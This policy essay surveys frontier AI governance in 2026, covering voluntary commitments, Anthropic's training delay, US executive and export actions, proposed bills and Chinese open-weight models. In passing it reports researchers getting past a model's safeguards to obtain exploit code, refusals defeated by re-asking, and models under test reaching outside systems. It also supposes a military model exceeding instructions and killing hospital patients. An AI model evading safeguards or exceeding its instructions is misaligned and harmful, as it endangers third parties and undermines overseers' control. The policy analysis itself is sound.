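In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was probably low. But they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, an argument that each new model weakens, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

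For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can shape the timing, scope and publication of such assessments because they grant access through private contracts.

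METR had much more access for a second review, which covered AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Even a company that publishes a threshold and takes it seriously can disagree with a well-informed outsider about whether a model has reached it, and under the Seoul commitments the company's view prevails.

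### The argument over voluntary commitments

Critics of voluntary commitments can point to much of this record. Companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Before the Seoul commitments, four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

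Companies also choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them or withdraw. Wang and colleagues add that a public pledge can make a company look responsible when it has changed nothing.

Competition makes the commitments harder to keep. If two developers have equally risky models and equally weak safeguards, and only one holds back, it loses customers while the public faces nearly the same danger from the other. Both might prefer that neither release, but neither has much reason to trust a promise that nobody enforces. The pressure to release is greatest when the promise to stop would matter most, because a model that crosses a dangerous threshold is probably also valuable.

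The best defense of the voluntary commitments is that the alternative in 2024 was often no rule at all. Companies from six countries made the Seoul commitments six months after Bletchley. SB 53 took effect about 19 months after Seoul, and only in California. Voluntary pledges can also outlast a government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the pledges companies had made to the White House.

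Supporters also argue that companies and governments need to learn what works before they write it into law. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague and changeable frameworks may suit that purpose, even though they are poor tools for holding companies to account. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, an exercise that a legislature could hardly have specified in 2024. METR described the trial in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

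The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not yet make safety claims in a form anyone could cleanly verify. A strict law would therefore have little to measure companies' compliance against, but a voluntary framework that relies on the same uncertain judgements deserves no more confidence.

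The promise to publish a safety framework shows how a voluntary commitment can become law. When it was made in Seoul in 2024, eight signatories could ignore it without legal penalty. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that failed to publish one would now risk a fine. The EU's code of practice also calls for signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office.

This is a real but partial success for the voluntary approach. California made the safety documents compulsory, but not the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks can't be reduced enough. Governments have continued to collect promises, including the White House Accord in September 2026 and the Paris Call in November.

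### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. He presented the essay as the second part of one from September, in which he had called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the main passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

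The company thus did something close to what it had stopped promising in February. A formal commitment is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so by waiting six weeks the company gave up a large part of a typical lead.

Anthropic's six-week delay probably has little effect on the wider race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In its model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one AI model, while its own research and that of its competitors continued.

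Lifland rates another of Anthropic's experiments more highly, in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The group estimates that applying this wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The short wait adds up because it applies repeatedly, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. All of these estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty.

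Anthropic's stated aim was to have better protection in place before training began, so the delay's success would depend on what its staff achieved in those weeks. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But one company acting alone can do much more about the safety of its own models than about the speed of the whole field.

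### Why joint restraint is legally risky

A delay that several companies agreed on would have more effect, but it could be illegal. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

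American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers lose when rivals jointly hold back better products. A company that decides on its own to slow down is generally safe. Anthropic could therefore delay its training by six weeks, but agreeing on the same delay with OpenAI and Google would look much more like the kind of agreement the law restricts. The Seoul commitments carry less of this risk because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself when to stop, though this independence is also one of their main weaknesses.

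The subscribers may well lose. Similar public statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies can say each was giving its own opinion on policy. But even an unsuccessful case costs money and can force companies to hand over internal messages, so their lawyers have reason to discourage detailed talks about slowing down. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one. Altman's view is easier to defend for sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, but Amodei has good reason to want legal protection before companies agree on a timetable for when each may train its next model.

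A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Amodei now proposes a compulsory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. Lifland supports this as a first step, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the American lead over China is far too short for that, so the United States would probably also need an international agreement.

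## United States federal policy in 2026: voluntary testing, an export order and proposed laws

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI in 2026, but in June its government forced one company to withdraw its two best models and had a say in which customers could try another company's. It used a nominally voluntary executive order, export controls written for other technologies, and private requests.

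### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Officials then drafted an order that, according to The Next Web, would have made developers submit frontier models for a 90-day government review before release. President Trump dropped that draft on 21 May, saying it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a much milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

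Much of the order, which the government published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer networks. It tells agencies to protect their own systems, to help rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 sets out how the government should deal with new models:

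1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
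4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 October, a few banks and power companies could have it on 31 October. The order doesn't specify when everyone else could have it.

The order identifies models by what they can do rather than by how much compute went into them, which avoids the main weakness of California's SB 53. But the only capability it tests for is hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was mediocre at finding software flaws. The threshold is also secret, so developers have to ask whether their models meet it.

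Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concluded from this clause that the order had ruled out "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It added that the order nevertheless creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

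### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. That included foreign employees at its American offices, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time,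 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop attackers from doing anything in the Amazon report, because they could have used a weaker model. The government could still reply that Fable 5 has Mythos-level hacking ability behind its safeguards, so even a small failure in them deserves more attention than the same behaviour in a weaker model.

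Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the government had made its own assessment of the risk and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for the assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

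Mayer Brown describes several parts of the order as new. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

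One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk that a model would reach "military-intelligence" users in countries such as China and Russia. The strictest action any American authority had taken against a frontier model was therefore based partly on concern about military use, but only by foreign states.

Commerce eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting listed organisations use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government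 earlier access to future models, staff to help with its tests, and computing power for its research.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this after seeing the models in advance. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that officials approved customers case by case. OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

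The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework to make such arrangements routine. They reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see the details. The headline quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

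The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A day earlier, a group of organisations had used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

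According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a company that joins may still share its models with other governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

Outsiders may also have lost a source of independent evidence. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

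### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the charge most strongly. Its author, Adam Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the result de facto licensing, so the charge is not purely partisan.

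GPT-5.6 fits the description well. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to wait, and the wider release came only after officials gave what Axios called a green light. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language about Anthropic's model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

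A request is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This is the best evidence for the licensing claim, because it comes from the official in charge of the penalty. His answer is also hard to reconcile with Section 3(c), although that clause states only that Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing. It leaves open whether officials can get much the same result through export law.

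But the United States has no licensing system, so the claim goes too far if it means that one exists. A driver who wants a licence can find out what the test involves and appeal if the examiner breaks the rules, but AI developers have no equivalent. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's post, nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Anthropic's case was also closer to a product recall than a licence refusal, since the company had already released Fable 5 after weeks of safeguard testing in which the government took part.

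The threat behind the requests may also be weaker than it looks. If a court agreed that remote access is not an export, the government would lose its main way to stop a company from offering a model over the internet. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security points out that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and suggests that the order strengthens both the companies and the White House. A developer that joins can help choose the trusted partners and learns the rules that its smaller rivals cannot read.

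So the government had something close to a licensing power over two companies in June and July 2026, without most of the protections that usually come with one. Conner worries that an administration could show favouritism by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other, or by blocking one company's release while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be difficult to find out because the framework is unpublished.

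### The administration's reasons

The executive order says that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates "new national security considerations", and that the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, the government should step in only for the few models that could do serious damage, and should then work with their developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the September signing of the industry accord, the vice president repeated this preference for working with companies over regulating them.

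The best argument for the administration's actions is that they were fast. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the executive order followed within about two months. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. The administration also believed that a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model. Those agencies know more about foreign hackers than a new civilian regulator would. Critics accept part of this argument. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute and on clear technical grounds.

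Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That is a reasonable objection to detailed rules that would be out of date within a year, but a weaker defence of private letters, because a company can't meet a standard in advance if it doesn't know what the standard is. Anthropic would presumably have built its new filter before launch if it had known the government would treat this kind of bypass as grounds for recall.

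The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on published hacking tests, and the questions might point enemies to real flaws. Neither reason explains why it also withholds the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who decides.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

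The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
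- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees all of this.

Banks similarly separate the people who take risks, the people who check them and the outside auditors. The document covers a wider range of dangers than the executive order, which provides for testing only for hacking. It also says companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

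The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines without having been audited.

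A company that fails to do these things faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Companies' uneven record on the Seoul commitments is a reason to doubt that a moral obligation will be enough, although six companies with dated promises are easier to monitor than 20 with vague ones. The accord's controls can also be enforced indirectly. If a company writes them into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state can seek a fine when the company ignores them.

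The accord could still lead to outside audits before Illinois begins requiring them in 2028, because the six companies have promised to hire auditors at the end of 2026. As with METR's reviews of Anthropic, much will depend on what the companies let the auditors see and publish.

### The bills in Congress

Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

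| Proposal | Models covered | Binding powers besides blocking | Stronger state laws | Defence or intelligence exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Frontier | No binding federal safety standards | Remain in force | None found in summaries |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Frontier | Approval required before release | Remain in force | None found in summaries |
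| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier | Government evaluators inside companies; developer liability; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Remain in force | None found in summaries |

The MONITOR Act would openly require companies to get permission before releasing a model, which critics say the administration already does quietly. Of the proposed laws, the SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal practices the most, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that the government issued an export order about two months after a new hacking model appeared.

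The last column is weak evidence that the bills would cover military AI, since a summary can leave out an exemption, and a bill can fail to cover military use without explicitly exempting it. For example, if a law requires approval before a developer "releases" a model, a company that installs a special version on a classified network could argue that it has released nothing. The SAFE AI Act's approach might work better here, because evaluators working inside the company would probably see that version during development. The act's liability rule would help less, because it applies to a model's unintended actions against third parties, and an army that uses a model in an attack normally intends the attack.

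### The government's own use

The government was also becoming one of the AI industry's most important customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security says the Department of War reached agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. It says this places advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters".

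Executive Order 14409 gives the military a large part in judging these models. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The government can get access to them up to a month before other trusted partners. The order calls for protections on that access, including limits on use, but leaves the details to the framework, which is not public. It does not require a model to pass any test before a soldier or an intelligence officer uses it.

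An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into an enemy's computers. The order's clearinghouse is meant to get flaws fixed, but the order doesn't require the NSA to report every flaw it finds with a borrowed model. There may be good reasons to keep some flaws secret in wartime, but the agency that decides how dangerous a model is would then also benefit from that danger. A civilian tester such as CAISI has much less of this conflict of interest.

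The accord has a similar gap, since a model violates it by breaking into a hospital's network accidentally but not by doing so on an intelligence agency's instructions. Limits on how the government may use these models therefore have to come from general law, internal directives and contracts. Negotiations over one such contract had already led to a court fight over the Pentagon's attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

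Suppose the military uses a frontier model to disable an enemy radar station, and the model exceeds its instructions and shuts down a civilian power grid, killing hospital patients. Neither the executive order nor the accord requires anyone to tell the public. SB 53 would require the developer to report the deaths to California unless its contract forbade reporting them. But the developer might never learn what had happened on a classified network, and the state has no authority over the military.

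## Chinese open-weight models and the reach of national rules

The American government could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company and runs its models on servers it controls. It has no such power over Moonshot AI in Beijing. In October, Moonshot AI announced its most capable model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, for anyone to deploy.

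### The geographic objection

Critics of frontier rules argue that rules in a few countries bind only developers that are based or sell there. A developer elsewhere can release an equally capable model, and if it publishes the weights, people in California or France can use the model without buying anything from it. The rules then burden the companies that obey them without preventing the danger.

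The objection applies to any national AI law, but it is strongest against rules for frontier models. A biased hiring program does its harm where an employer uses it, and the government there can fine the employer. But a malicious user might need only one downloaded copy of a frontier model to cause a catastrophe.

Some Chinese models also fall outside these rules because they took too little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's 10^26, so SB 53 would not have covered either model even if its developer had been based in San Francisco. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch very tentatively estimates that GPT-5 took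 eleven times as much compute to train. Moonshot's newest model may be above the thresholds, but Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the launch announcement gives no compute figure.

European law formally reaches further because it applies to foreign providers, and the Commission could designate one of these models and order its withdrawal. Moonshot could then close its European service and Hugging Face could take down the model's page, but neither could delete the copies people had already made. American federal policy does not attempt this. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington considered a ban during the summer and decided against it.

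National rules can still affect how downloaded models are used, because the largest ones are hard to run. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most businesses will rent such a model from a hosting company, and a government can regulate hosting companies on its territory. Those rules would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal gang. They will also become less effective over time, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

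### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is subject to American law, so open-weight models are partly a domestic problem for the United States.

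The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than any one reading. Epoch AI put the average at four months, or 8 index points, for early 2026.

These figures may make the open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for. When the US government's CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

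For catastrophic risk, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous skills matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed on cyber tasks like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined a task, but its built-in refusals gave little protection because the testers simply asked again.

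In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

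A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Although a large gap remained at the top, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network, though perhaps not very different from a badly run one. In October, Epoch AI reported that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

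### Distillation

Followers keep up partly through distillation. The company behind the weaker model (the student) sends many prompts to the stronger one (the teacher), often through the ordinary paid service, and keeps the good answers. It then trains the student to predict those answers word by word. The company still needs a capable base model, but it saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

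Suppose an American developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model, and a competitor uses the teacher's outputs and 8 × 10^24 operations to train a student model that is nearly as good at programming. SB 53 would impose duties on the developer for the teacher but none on the competitor for the student. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to get around compute thresholds. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because the competitor can leave every refusal out of the training data.

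Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens a frontier-only approach considerably, since each advance that the rules cover makes the next uncovered model cheaper to build. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so rules could slow it by requiring frontier developers to identify bulk customers and watch for suspicious patterns of prompts. The stronger model's refusals may also limit what can be copied. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which would make sense if the American models had refused to write exploits.

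On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

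Distillation is common, as the Chinese officials say, and is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is to build a competitor, but a contract, like a safety law, is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. How much distillation matters is in dispute. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Officials who want tighter controls have an interest in the first view, and Chinese developers have an interest in the second. Epoch's compute estimates can't settle the dispute, because a low figure could reflect copying, good engineering or both.

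### Chips in other countries' data centres

The United States has tried to extend the reach of its rules by controlling hardware. It already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centre owners in third countries who want American chips must now consider who their customers are.

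The rule could slow Chinese model releases. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely. If each release still arrived 64 days behind the frontier, a 180-day release cycle would let Moonshot's lag grow from 64 days to 244 before the next release, with an average of about five months. With a 365-day cycle, the lag would peak at 429 days and average about eight months. Other Chinese laboratories might release models in between, but they depend on similar chips.

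As safety policy, though, the rule is crude. It does nothing about weights already on the internet. It also restricts a Chinese laboratory that tests every model thoroughly as much as one that tests nothing, so it gives nobody a reason to make a release safer, though it can delay a dangerous one.

### What China requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, whatever the size of the model. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination and keep out content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the political system. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

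A Chinese technical document from February 2024 specifies how to test a model for this purpose. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material visibly and in the file's metadata. In some respects these requirements are stricter than SB 53, which sets no test that a model must pass.

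However, the Chinese measures mainly concern content and consumers. They have no special tier for frontier models, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They cover DeepSeek's chatbot in Shanghai, but they do not appear to regulate what someone in Brazil does with DeepSeek's weights, and they would not cover a system that an army uses internally. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted China among the governments that already had frontier AI regulation, which is generous if it refers to these measures. He also mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would tie extra scrutiny to training compute.

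China addresses the geographic problem through the measures, which let regulators have network operators block foreign services that break the rules. Few democracies would want that power, and blocking works much better against a website than against a file that has already spread.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and support research on frontier safety. These commitments carry no penalties, like the earlier Seoul commitments, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework on time.

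Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of restraint than any of these signatures. The company found that the model got better at hacking during training, although, according to Maier, nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot then removed security-related material from two stages of training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

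The precaution therefore removed less than a fifth of the increase over Kimi K3. Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check that comparison because the test is internal. The principle also sets no fixed limit, since each time Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot may release one that is slightly worse.

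### Whether small developers will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the spread of capability goes well beyond China. In their model, even a developer with a tiny fixed budget eventually comes close to the leaders. They start from a standard formula for how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls with training compute C:

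loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The exponent is small, so each further reduction in loss takes a much larger increase in compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Now compare a leader that multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year with a small developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make that compute 2.8 times as effective. If both start with $1,000, the formula gives these results:

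| Years from start | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

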